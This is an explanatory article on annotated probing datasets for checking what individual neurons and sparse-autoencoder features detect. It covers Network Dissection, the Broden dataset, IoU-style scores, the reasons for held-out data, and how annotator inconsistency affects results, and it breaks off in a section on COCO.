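# Annotated Probing Datasets for Testing Interpretations of Neurons

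## What a probing dataset is and how it tests a claim about a neuron

A probing dataset is a collection of images or texts that researchers run through a trained neural network to find out what the network's individual parts respond to. Some papers, including *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), use the term "probe dataset". An annotated probing dataset also has labels, made by people or software, that show where things occur in it, such as which pixels of a photograph belong to a car or which words of a sentence are plural nouns. These labels let researchers check a statement such as "this neuron detects cars" by counting rather than by relying on their impression of a few pictures. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) liken the procedure to the way neuroscientists characterise a biological neuron.

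### Units and their activation maps

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each producing many numbers that the next layer uses. A *unit* is any part of the network that gives one number per input, or one number per position in the input. That number is the unit's activation, and a unit "fires" when its activation is high. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts single neurons, weighted sums of neurons, and the features of sparse autoencoders as units.

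In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, a unit is usually a channel, which is one small filter that the network applies at every place in the picture. Its outputs form a grid called the unit's *activation map*, with high values wherever the filter found what it responds to. The grid is much coarser than the photograph, so Zhou and colleagues enlarge it by interpolation until every pixel has a value. The project page for *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, lists unit 13 in the fifth convolutional layer of one network as "lamps" and unit 53 as "stairways". Such names are interesting, and need checking, because the developers trained that network only to tell types of place apart and nobody showed it where a lamp was.

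A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A neuron in the model outputs a number at every token, so its activation map for a sentence is a row of numbers.

Neurons are often hard to name, because one neuron may fire for several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), on the activations of a layer. The SAE learns to reconstruct each set of activations by combining a few active features from a very long list. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses SAEs with 65,000 to 1 million features, of which roughly 20 to 200 are active at a time. Like a neuron, each feature has an activation map, with one number per token, or per patch in an image model. But a feature is an approximation learned after the original network was trained, so when it fails to match a concept,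 the problem may be the SAE rather than the name.

A *concept* here is a property that a person can name and an annotator can mark as present or absent, such as "wheel" or "plural noun". The *explanation* of a unit is the concept or combination of concepts that a method assigns to it.

### Why the strongest examples cannot settle the claim

The claim "this unit detects cars" implies that the unit should fire on every input that contains a car and on no others. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) phrases the claim as activation on "all and only" the inputs that match the explanation, and its examples from GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, show that each part can fail separately. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evenings, but not in one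 that mentioned Thursday as the day for groceries. It also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

The usual way to name a unit checks very little of this. Researchers sort a dataset by the unit's activation and describe what the few top inputs have in common. Recent papers still do this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a pipeline that passes the 25 top images for each feature to GPT-5.5 and keeps the reply as the feature's label. In the user study of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named a unit from five top images. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, object that evaluations of SAEs on images still rely largely on proxy measures or on people looking at examples.

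If all 25 images show cars, the unit fires most strongly on pictures with cars. But the selection kept only images on which the unit fired, so it can't include a car on which the unit did not fire. Tian and colleagues measured how often features in language-model SAEs fail to fire on inputs that resemble their known examples. For each feature they collected 15 passages on which it fired, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of the new ones made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor writing by GPT-4.1-mini does not seem to be the cause. Human raters, who did not know which passages were which, judged 79% of the passages that had failed to trigger a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, against 83%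 of those that had triggered it. The 6% share is small, but it would probably be higher without the filter that Tian and colleagues applied, which removed rare features and features that needed a longer context. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled passed this filter, and they suspect it of favouring simple ones.

The top-ranked examples also don't show what makes the unit fire more weakly, which may be something different. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) opens with a model known to have learned a bias. The bias was visible in images with mid-range activations but not in those with the highest.

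A neuron's top-ranked examples also depend on the dataset they are drawn from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they reported events and began with a date. In a set of novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of bags and pockets. Anyone who had seen only one of the three lists would have formed a clear but wrong idea of the neuron. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) lists several assumptions that such displays encourage but do not justify, including the assumption that a picture of the input that most activates a unit is representative of the unit's behaviour.

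Researchers still use top examples partly because they take little work to evaluate. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that a human rater who judges only the strongest inputs has to look at a few dozen, whereas nearly every other score needs a label on every input, including the great majority that lack the concept. An annotated probing dataset reduces this work because the same labels can be reused for every unit in any network studied later.

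### The test in its general form

The researcher first runs the model on the whole probing dataset and records the unit's activation at every position. The researcher then pairs each activation with a label, which is 1 where the annotator marked the concept and 0 elsewhere. For an image, the labels form a *concept mask*, a map of the pixels where the concept is present. For a text, they are *token labels*, one per token. Finally, the researcher computes how well the activations and labels agree.

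Many scores first turn the activations into a yes or a no by means of a threshold, so that each position is either active or inactive. Let *A* be the number of active positions, *C* the number of positions with the concept label, and *B* the number with both. Then

- the *share of firing explained* is *B*/*A*, which is low if the unit often fires on other things;
- the *share of concept detected* is *B*/*C*, which is low if the unit misses many cars;
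- intersection over union, or *IoU*, is *B*/(*A* + *C* − *B*), which both kinds of error pull down.

The first two have standard names, precision and recall, but papers differ on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that the names depend on what is taken as the truth. *B*/*A* is the precision if researchers treat the unit as a classifier of cars and take the labels as the truth, but it is the recall if they use the explanation to predict the unit's activations and take those activations as the truth. Neither convention is wrong, so the plain descriptions are safer.

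Every test of this type involves four choices. Oikarinen and colleagues found these choices in evaluations as different as crowdsourced ratings and predictions by language models.

The researcher can take inputs from the model's training or validation data, or from a collection built for probing, such as Broden, the set of labelled images used in Network Dissection. Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5 write sentences around words that fitted each explanation, and added sentences on which the neuron fired, taken from a large corpus.

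People or a model can label the inputs. When researchers generate inputs from an instruction, the instruction can serve as the label. A labeling error looks the same as an error by the unit, because the score shows only that the labels and the unit's responses disagree.

The third choice is granularity, meaning the size of the piece that gets one label and one activation, such as a whole image, a pixel, a sentence, or a token. It can differ from the granularity at which the network produces activations. For instance, Bolukbasi and colleagues record their neuron's activation at a single position that represents the whole sentence, although BERT produces an activation at every token.

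Finally, the metric is the formula that turns the two lists into a score. Changing only the metric can change the verdict, and many commonly used metrics fail simple checks that Oikarinen and colleagues devised.

### Labels for an input and labels for a location

Granularity decides whether a test can separate concepts that tend to appear together. Take one photograph of a car on a road and divide it into 100 cells, of which the car covers 12 and the visible road 30. Two units respond to it. Unit P is active in 10 cells, 9 of them on the car and 1 on the road. Unit Q is active in 25 cells, 24 on the road and 1 on the car. (The numbers are invented for the purpose.)

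| | Whole-image label "car" | Whole-image label "road" | Active cells on the car | Active cells on the road | IoU with car mask | IoU with road mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit P | match | match | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Unit Q | match | match | 1 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0.03 | 0.77 |

With labels for the whole image, the record for both units shows only that the unit fired and that a car and a road were present, so no formula can distinguish the two units. The masks make it possible to distinguish them because they show where in the image the car and the road are.

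Adding photographs with whole-image labels helps to separate two concepts only to the extent that some photographs show one without the other. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) compared the marking of roads and sidewalks on 407 images from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, and 149 of them had no car. A road unit would fire on many of those 149 and a car unit on few. Trains are harder to separate from tracks because they are almost always on them. *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation* (Kolesnikov and Lampert, 2016) studied systems that learn to find objects from whole-image labels alone, and these systems kept confusing trains with tracks and boats with water. After an annotator spent a few seconds per class marking which recurring image patterns belonged to the object, the share of speedboats located correctly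 rose from 42% to 80%. The study did not test units, but the ambiguity in the labels is the same.

Some concepts, such as "kitchen", describe a whole image. Broden therefore labels scenes and textures for the full image, while most of its other labels are per pixel. A unit that scores well on "kitchen" could be responding to an oven, which a full-image label cannot rule out.

Located labels show where a unit fires, but not what in the image made it fire there. Shetty and colleagues erased cars from photographs and ran a segmentation network, which assigns a category to every pixel, on the results. In 21% of the images with both a car and a road, the network's marking of the road changed appreciably, although the road was still there. Activations inside a network can also depend on distant surroundings, so a unit that fires where the cars are may depend on the road beneath them.

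### What the test leaves to other methods

A probing dataset is different from a *trained probe*, which is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a concept from the activations of many units at once, commonly as a weighted sum. A probe can use the same annotated dataset, but its success shows only that information about the concept is present somewhere in those units, not that any single unit represents it. Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches using F1, the harmonic mean of the two shares above. Randomly chosen neurons scored 0.00 when tested directly against explanations of other neurons. A probe trained on 16 random neurons scored 0.69, higher than the 0.56 that single neurons scored when tested directly against their own explanations. The probe predicted the concept by combining neurons that did not represent it individually.

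Agreement with labels is also a correlation. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) separates methods that compare activations with concepts from methods that look for a causal relationship, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) criticizes top examples for yielding only correlational explanations. Finding out what a unit does to the model's output requires an intervention. Huang and colleagues give the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replace the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value on a prompt about a different year, and check whether the answer changes to match. They distinguish between a concept that a model encodes and a concept that it uses. A unit may match every car mask in the dataset even though the later layers don't use it.

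## Why the test uses data the model was not trained on

Researchers sometimes run this test on the model's training data, but there are three reasons to use other data. The training set usually lacks labels for the concepts of interest, the model may have memorised parts of it, and an explanation that a method chose because it fitted some inputs needs to be scored on different ones. These reasons are easy to confuse because they all seem to call for "held-out" data, which can mean either data not used to train the model or data not used to choose the explanation. The same images can be held out from one of these steps but not the other.

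### Labels that the training set lacks

Many of the image networks that researchers have probed learned from Places365, a collection of 1.8 million photographs, each labelled with one of 365 types of scene. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes how paid workers checked the labels by answering whether each photograph showed, for example, a cliff. The label "bedroom" does not record whether the room has a lamp, let alone which pixels the lamp covers. ImageNet, the other common training set, has one object label per image. Some of the networks that Bau and colleagues examined in 2017 learned without human labels, by colouring grey photographs or solving picture puzzles.

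Detailed labels take far more work. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) reports that each image in ADE20K, one of the collections that make up Broden, has 19.5 outlined objects on average. ADE20K has about 25,000 images labeled at that level of detail.

This argument is only about the cost of annotation, so masks drawn on training images would satisfy it equally well. It has also weakened now that segmentation models can label any photograph. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) already used a segmentation model this way.

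### Memorised examples

A network can do well on its training images by storing facts about individual ones. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which a convolutional network learned random labels for its training images. Nothing in the images predicted the labels, so the network must have memorised them. Suppose a training set contains 40 photographs of one air show, and a unit has come to respond to the grandstand behind the runway. Its activations would tend to coincide with aeroplanes in the training images but not in photographs of other airfields, so only the new photographs would show that the unit is not an aeroplane detector.

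For single units, testing on data the model was not trained on is a precaution against a plausible problem, but the Network Dissection experiments do not measure how common that problem is. Bau and colleagues scored units on Broden in 2017 and on validation images in 2020. To measure the effect, they would have needed to score the same units on both training images and fresh images from the same source. For SAE features, the test data must also be kept separate from the activations used to train the SAE.

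### The best of many candidates

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe naming units as roughly the reverse of machine learning. Training searches for a network that matches given labels, while naming searches for a label that matches a given unit. Either search can find a match that holds only by chance in the data used. Developers therefore measure a classifier's accuracy on a separate test set, and explanations need one for the same reason.

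A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Take a unit that responds to nothing nameable, so that its ten strongest images are in effect a random draw, and a concept that occurs in 10% of images. The probability that at least 5 of the 10 images show the concept is

*P* = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 5 to 10, ≈ 0.0016,

or about 1 in 600. If the researcher had proposed that one concept beforehand, this would be good evidence. But Broden has 1,197 concepts. If each occurred in 10% of images, about two would pass for every meaningless unit. Treating the concepts as independent, 86% of such units would have at least one, so in a layer of 512 of them about 440 would receive a name.

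A second test uses the unit's ten strongest images from a fresh part of the data and checks only the concepts that passed the first. A concept that passed by chance has a 0.0016 probability of passing again, so the expected number of false names falls from two per unit to 0.003, or fewer than two in the whole layer. The second test removes few correct names, because a concept that appears in 80% of a unit's strongest images passes it more than 99% of the time.

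Real concepts fit neither assumption. They occur together, as roads and cars do, so false names come in groups, although their average number is still two. Most concepts are also much rarer than 10%. For a concept in 1% of images, the probability of appearing in 5 of 10 images drops to about 1 in 40 million, so false names will mostly be common things such as "wall" or "sky".

Larger samples help too, and Yan and colleagues derive by how much. Suppose that the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree, and that a method compares *m* candidate concepts on *n* randomly drawn images. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, all *m* measured scores lie within

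√( ln(2*m*/*δ*) / 2*n* )

of their true values. The proof gives each candidate an equal share, *δ*/*m*, of the permitted probability of error. With 10,000 images and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one concept fixed in advance and 2.3 points for the best of 1,197. A long list of candidates therefore costs fairly little when every image counts.

A high score on a rare concept deserves less trust than the size of the dataset suggests, because for IoU, *n* is only the number of images on which the unit fires or the concept is present. In one case that Yan and colleagues simulate, a unit fires on 5% of images and the concept occurs in one image in a thousand. Only about 500 of 10,000 images then count, and the formula gives a margin of 10 points for the best of 1,197, although the true IoU is below 2%. This margin is a worst-case guarantee, so typical errors are smaller.

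Yan and colleagues also propose a check that needs no new data. They draw 100 resampled versions of the probing dataset, repeat the naming on each, and report a set of names that covers at least 95 of the runs. In a network trained on ImageNet, the names from Network Dissection varied less than those from CLIP-Dissect, which labels units with the help of a model trained on images and text. Yan and colleagues suggest this may be because Broden's masks include location information. Resampling reveals when a name depends on only a few images, but it can't replace new data because chance patterns in the original dataset carry over to every resampled version.

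### An aeroplane detector tested on two datasets

Bau and colleagues (2020) named a unit in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on Places365, using one set of images and then examined it on a different set. Five of the Places365 scene classes concern aviation, including "runway" and "hangar", but their images do not always contain aeroplanes and no label mentions one. Bau and colleagues ran the network on Places365's validation images, which were not used in training, and used a segmentation model to mark 1,825 concepts in them. They counted a unit as active wherever its activation was in its own top 1%, computed its IoU with every concept, and named it after the best match. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer best matched "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%.

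Because the images were new to the network, memorisation cannot explain this score. Lucky selection could still explain it, since the same images were used to pick "airplane" out of 1,825 candidates and to calculate the 9.0%, but this is unlikely here. If a unit is active on 1% of positions and has no relation to a concept, its IoU should be below 1%, however common the concept is. A large overlap is also unlikely to arise by chance with this much data. Bau and colleagues give the number of validation images as 36,500, so the unit's active area adds up to 365 whole photographs. Even an IoU of 4%, the lowest they accept, requires an overlap the size of nearly 15 photographs. (The *Places* paper gives half as many validation images, which would halve both figures.) Chance selection is a bigger danger for names based on only ten or twenty top images.

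The other collection was ImageNet, which Bau and colleagues say shares no images or classes with the Places365 training set. They had already fixed the unit's name before this test. They counted a detection whenever the unit's activation exceeded 23.4 anywhere in a picture. This rule separated ImageNet's two aeroplane classes, "airliner" and "warplane", from its other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane pictures classified correctly and the share of other pictures classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

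The result supports the name better than the IoU alone, but it is weaker than it sounds. Only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the unit were right on 85.6% of the pictures in each group, then in ImageNet's ordinary mix only about 1 in 85 of the pictures above the threshold would show an airliner or a warplane. The test also ignores location, so a unit that responded to open sky might do well on it. The IoU on scene images is some evidence against the sky explanation, because there the unit had to fire on the aeroplane itself. Bau and colleagues also chose unit 150 from a layer of 512 as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

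### Overlap between Broden and the training sets

In 2017 Bau and colleagues used Broden to probe networks trained on ImageNet, Places365 and its predecessor, Places205. They do not discuss whether Broden shares images with those training sets. It may, because the photographs in the ADE20K part of Broden came from LabelMe, SUN and Places.

A network trained on Places probably has not seen the photographs from SUN, because Zhou and colleagues compared the two collections and removed duplicates before releasing Places. However, they compared photographs only within each scene category, so a photograph filed under "canyon" in one collection and "mountain" in the other could remain in both. The check also does not cover the photographs that ADE20K took from Places itself, so the network may have seen those.

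Anyone can check this image by image, because ADE20K's files name the source of each photograph. ADE20K's record for a picture of a fountain lists the Places database as the source, and a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face lists SUN for a picture of a church apse. However, the fountain picture may have been added to ADE20K after Bau and colleagues assembled Broden. It is training image 23,443, but the ADE20K paper describes only 20,210 training images. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory that hosts the dataset, now lists 25,574.

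Any overlap between Broden and the training data would do limited harm. A network trained on Places would have seen the shared photographs with scene labels but without Broden's masks, so it could not have learned "lamp" from Broden's annotations. The remaining risk is that the network memorised the photographs, and rescoring the units without the photographs from Places would show how much this matters.

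A bigger problem may be that the test images resemble some networks' training data more than others'. Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors in networks trained on Places than in networks trained on ImageNet, and suggested that scenes encourage a network to detect objects because they contain many of them. But Places took its scene categories from SUN, and ADE20K's images were chosen to cover the same categories. The Places networks were therefore tested on familiar kinds of picture, which could explain part of the difference even if no photograph appeared in both datasets.

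### Choosing and scoring on the same inputs

Oikarinen and colleagues say that the data used to evaluate an explanation should not overlap with the data used to generate it. It is hard to count how many researchers follow this rule. Oikarinen and colleagues compare 19 studies by metric, source of labels and granularity, but do not list whether each study kept the two sets of data separate. Five of the studies generate new inputs from the explanation, so the two sets are automatically separate.

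Network Dissection ranks all 1,197 concepts for a unit on Broden and reports the top concept's IoU on the same images. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues does the same with validation images, but it uses separate images to find out which units the network needs for recognising a ski resort. It ranks the units on training images and measures the effect of removing them on validation images, expressly to avoid overfitting.

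*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* shows that the stricter procedure is feasible. It randomly splits the ADE20K and Pascal parts of Broden, using 60% of the images to learn explanations, 20% for tuning and 20% to report results.

| Score | Had the network trained on these images? | Did the same images select the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues (2017), IoU on Broden | Possibly, for Places networks | Yes |
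| Bau and colleagues (2020), IoU on Places365 validation images | No | Yes |
| Bau and colleagues (2020), aeroplane accuracy on ImageNet | No | No |
| *Overlooked factors*, results on the reserved 20% | Possibly, for ADE20K images | No |

Setting aside test data leaves too few images of rare concepts. Broden accepts a concept with as few as 10 images, and its scene classes average 38. A 20% test set would have two images of a 10-image concept and seven or eight of an average scene class, too few for a useful score. Researchers who want to keep training and test data separate therefore have to drop the rarest concepts or collect more examples of them.

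If a developer does not disclose a language model's training text, nobody else can confirm that the model has never read a given sentence. Public corpora with human token labels are a poor choice in this respect because their sentences may have been online for years. Text written after the model's release is safer. So are sentences composed for the test, like those Huang and colleagues obtained from GPT-3.5, though a generator can repeat stock sentences that both models have read. Researchers can also compare a unit's score on an old corpus with its score on new text of the same kind. A large drop could mean that the model was trained on the old corpus, although a change in style could also cause it. Researchers don't need the developer's help to keep the sentences that suggested an explanation separate from those used to score it, and doing so guards against choosing an explanation that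 fits only by chance, whatever the model has read.

### When the new data are too different

Probing data can also differ too much from the training data. Explanations often change with the probing dataset, so *Overlooked factors* recommends using one whose distribution resembles that of the training data, and applying the resulting explanations only to images like those in the probing dataset. Close-ups of single objects, for example, are unlike the images a scene classifier is trained on. If a "bed" unit does not activate on a catalogue photograph of a bed, the name may be wrong, or the unit may detect beds well in bedrooms but not in close-ups.

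Fresh data from the training distribution, such as Places365's validation images, are usually the better choice for finding out what a unit does in the network's normal operation. Image generators can produce such data on demand. Bau and colleagues probed a generator trained to produce pictures of kitchens, and each new random input gave them another picture to label. On 1,600 generated kitchens, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture contained a large window.

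Held-out data from the same distribution as the training data share its peculiarities. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model in which a unit named for lung opacity actually responds to markings particular to one hospital. If opacity and the markings occur together in the training set, they will also occur together in a random held-out portion of it, and the unit will pass the test. X-rays from another hospital might show one without the other. It makes sense to choose the name on one portion of the held-out data, score it on another, and then test the same name on data from elsewhere. A good score on that outside data adds support that the first two portions cannot give. A poor score could mean that the name is wrong or that the network doesn't work well on the new data.

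## Pixel labels made by people

Bau and colleagues built Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", for Network Dissection in 2017. They combined five existing collections rather than drawing new masks. The annotators of those collections had followed different instructions and used different lists of names, and some of these differences remain in the combined labels.

### What Broden contains

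ADE20K has labels for objects and their parts in indoor and outdoor scenes. Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part both use photographs from Pascal VOC 2010, an object-recognition competition. Pascal-Context has labels for objects and their surroundings, and Pascal-Part has labels for parts such as heads and wheels. OpenSurfaces has labels for materials such as wood and metal, and the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) has labels for textures such as "striped".

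| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | What carries the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE20K | 38 | Whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE20K, Pascal-Context | 491 | Pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE20K, Pascal-Part | 854 | Pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | Pixels |
| Texture | 47 | DTD | 140 | Whole image |
| Colour | 11 | Software | 59,250 | Pixels |

The table's class counts add up to 1,376, but Broden has only 1,197 classes. The extra 179 appear to come from counting a name once in every category where it occurs. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, a study of how networks encode concepts across several units, dropped eight scenes that had no validation images and counted 682 concepts with pixel masks among the remaining 1,189. The 507 without masks match the 460 remaining scenes plus the 47 textures, so no scene or texture name is repeated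 in another category. The other four categories have 861 entries for 682 names, or 179 more entries than names.

Colours are probably not among the repeats either. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released adds "-c" to colour names and "-s" to scene names, which keeps the colour orange separate from the fruit. If so, the repeated names must be shared among objects, parts and materials. "Door" is a likely example, since ADE20K labels a room's door as an object and a car's door as a part.

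The 2017 paper does not give the total number of images in Broden. Fong and Vedaldi put it at over 60,000. This fits the colour row of the table, which implies at least 59,250 images, since a class cannot occur in more images than the dataset contains. The same row implies that the average colour name occurs in nearly every image. Labelling whole images "blue" would therefore separate very few of them, so a test for colour units depends almost entirely on where each colour appears in the image.

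Only about 17,800 photographs in Broden, less than a third of the dataset, have a scene label (468 classes times 38 images per class).

### Merging the vocabularies

The five collections name things differently, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that shared a synonym until every class corresponded to an English word. ADE20K makes this easier because many of its class names are lists of synonyms, which the released code splits at the commas. A class from another collection can then join an ADE20K class if one of its names is on the list.

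Some synonyms are too general to use this way. For example, "machine" is a synonym for "car", so any other class that listed "machine" would merge with cars. Bau and colleagues excluded 29 such words. They also dropped words for position, such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least 10 images.

Ten images can be too few to train a probe. Fong and Vedaldi divided Broden into training and validation images and trained a probe for each concept to recognise images containing it. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the probe did worse than the best single unit for 133 concepts. Of these concepts, 103 appeared in at most 20 training images, and Fong and Vedaldi attribute the failures to overfitting.

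A pixel can have several labels at once. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that Pascal-Part labels "left front cat leg". In Broden it has three labels:

- "cat", which also covers cats from the other collections;
- "leg", likewise shared across collections;
- "black", which software added.

Broden's labels omit "left" and "front", so researchers cannot use them to test whether a unit responds more to front legs than to back legs. They can still find cat legs by selecting the pixels labeled both "cat" and "leg". But the standard test compares a unit with one label at a time, and "leg" is broad. ADE20K also labels the legs of chairs and tables, and merging by English word probably puts them in the same class. Suppose that cat legs made up 5% of all "leg" pixels. A unit that fired on every cat leg and nowhere else would have an IoU of only 0.05 with "leg", even though it detected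 cat legs perfectly.

### Labels that nobody drew

Although Bau and colleagues describe Broden's concepts as human-labelled, no person marked the colours. Software gives each pixel one of the eleven common English colour names, using a classification from earlier research on how people use those names. The label describes the pixel rather than the object, so the leg of a white cat in deep shadow could easily be labelled grey or black. These labels are appropriate for testing a unit that responds to dark pixels, but less so for one that responds to black animals under any lighting.

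People labeled the textures, but only for whole images. DTD has 120 pictures for each of 47 texture words, 5,640 in all. Broden averages 140 images per texture, which implies about 6,580 labels, so some pictures have more than one label.

The kind of picture also varies by texture. In their paper on *CoProNN*, a method for explaining classifiers, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) found that Broden's "striped" set consisted of patches from animals, such as tigers and fish, while the "dotted" and "chequered" sets showed clothing, materials or computer drawings. A unit that responds to a cheetah's spots may therefore do poorly on "dotted" because it has never learned to respond to fabric. The researchers also used an image generator to make pictures from the texture names alone, and these were no better at capturing what distinguishes five kinds of animal. This suggests that the problem is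 partly that words like "dotted" are too general, and that choosing better pictures for Broden would not fully solve it.

The texture words also match human descriptions of units poorly. Zhou and colleagues showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, the image patches that most activated each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 75% of the object names that Network Dissection had taken from Broden, but only 39% of the texture names. The 39% is a rough figure, because only 23 units in that layer had texture names. Raters accepted 96% of the descriptions that people had written for the same 23 units, so people could describe what these units responded to. In an earlier layer, Network Dissection named one unit "chequered" where people had written "windows".

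### Who drew the masks

A single expert annotator labelled ADE20K, using the web tool LabelMe to outline and name everything in each image. The list of names was open-ended, which makes consistent labelling hard because the annotator has to remember what a similar object was called thousands of images earlier. Having one annotator helps with consistency, but that person's habits affect the whole dataset.

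The small team that annotated Pascal-Context started with a list of labels and could add new ones when none fitted. Pascal-Part has a fixed list of parts for each class of object, such as cat.

OpenSurfaces relied on workers from Mechanical Turk. They outlined regions made of a single material in photographs, mostly of interiors, and separate tasks asked workers to judge the quality of the outlines and to name the material. This arrangement can catch a careless outline or an eccentric name. It is less useful for finding surfaces that nobody outlined, because the later workers see only the regions that an earlier worker chose. (The citation for OpenSurfaces in the 2017 Network Dissection paper is to *Intrinsic Images in the Wild*, a later work by some of the same researchers.)

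The script that rebuilds Broden downloads the July 2016 release of ADE20K, so corrections in later releases do not reach Broden unless someone changes the script and repeats the merge.

### Disagreement about outlines, names and omissions

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues measured how consistent the ADE20K annotator was. They chose 61 validation images at random and had the same person label them again after six months. On average, 82.4% of the pixels received the same label both times. The other 17.6% fall into three groups of similar size:

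| Kind of difference | Average share of pixels | Median share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| The outline ran elsewhere | 5.7% | 4.8% |
| The object had a different name | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| The object was missing from one version | 5.9% | 2.6% |

Most images had small differences in outlines, especially around trees and buildings, which people can trace with more or less care. Naming differences were negligible in the typical image but very large in a few, possibly because renaming a big object, such as from "car" to "truck", changes the label of every pixel inside it.

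Small differences between outlines lower IoU more when the object is small. Suppose two people outline a square object, and one draws the line one pixel further out on every side. The two masks have an IoU of 0.96 if the object is 100 pixels wide, but 0.69 if it is 10 pixels wide. In the 10-pixel case, a unit that reproduced one person's mask exactly would score only 0.69 against the other's. Broden's images are available at widths of 224, 227 and 384 pixels, so many parts and distant objects are closer to the 10-pixel case.

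Annotators who relabel their own images will probably agree with their first labels more than another person would. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues therefore asked two experienced outside annotators to label 20 validation images. One differed from the original annotator on 58.5% of the pixels and the other on 75%.

The annotators disagreed most about which objects to label. For the closer of the two outside annotators, missing objects affected 35.8% of pixels and differences in naming affected 14.9%. Differences in outline affected 7.9%, little more than when the original annotator repeated the work. The outside annotators drew about 16 segments per image, compared with 29 for the original annotator.

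Merging synonyms, as Broden does, corrects only some naming differences. It can join "car" and "auto", but pixels that an annotator labeled "truck" remain in a separate class. Merging also doesn't add labels for objects that annotators missed.

The 20 images are a small sample, and Zhou, Zhao and colleagues attribute many of the differences to poor work by the outside annotators. The results are therefore more useful as evidence that people differ in thoroughness than as an estimate of ADE20K's error rate.

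Bau and colleagues report a "human consistency" of 76% to 91% for the layers of AlexNet, but this measures how often raters accepted a written description of a unit's strongest image patches, not agreement about masks.

### What an unmarked pixel means

A pixel without the label "lamp" may belong to something else or to a lamp that nobody looked for. A test that treats every unlabeled pixel as a negative example doesn't distinguish between the two. In the code that Bau and colleagues released, 0 means only "no label". It covers both pixels that an annotator examined but could not name and objects that the annotator overlooked.

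Bau and colleagues partly solved this by computing a unit's IoU with a concept only over images that have at least one label from the concept's category. Images from DTD and OpenSurfaces, for example, have no object labels, so a car unit's score doesn't drop when it responds to an unlabeled car in one of them.

However, the rule checks the category, not the individual concept. Pascal-Part outlines chairs without marking their parts, whereas ADE20K marks chair legs. If a Pascal photograph shows a person sitting on a chair, the part labels on the person's head and arms make the photograph count for every part in Broden, including "leg". If a unit fires on the chair's legs, the test counts those pixels as errors, although no annotator of that photograph was asked to mark them.

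Some gaps occur within a single collection. ADE20K's annotator labelled parts exhaustively in the validation images but not in the training images, so a training image with no wheel label may still contain a wheel. Material labels have similar gaps. Broden's 32 material classes average 1,703 images each, or about 54,500 labels in total. That is about two materials for each of the roughly 25,000 photographs from OpenSurfaces, and most rooms contain more.

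Fong and Vedaldi used a stricter rule for masks, computing IoU only over images in which the concept is labelled somewhere. An unlabelled cat can then affect the score only if another cat in the same photograph is labelled. But the rule also excludes most of the photographs that would show a unit responding to other things. A unit that responds to cats, dogs and horses would score nearly as well for cats as a unit that responds only to cats. Researchers who want to keep those photographs need a dataset whose annotators deliberately checked for the concept.

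### COCO, part datasets and CUB

COCO, a collection of everyday photographs that Microsoft and several universities released in 2014, comes closer to this for a short list of concepts. Workers recorded which object categories each photograph contained, then marked the individual objects and outlined them. Several people checked each photograph for each group of categories. The released labels cover 80 categories, including "car", "dog" and "chair". If a photograph has no "dog" mask, it probably contains no dog, because people looked for one.

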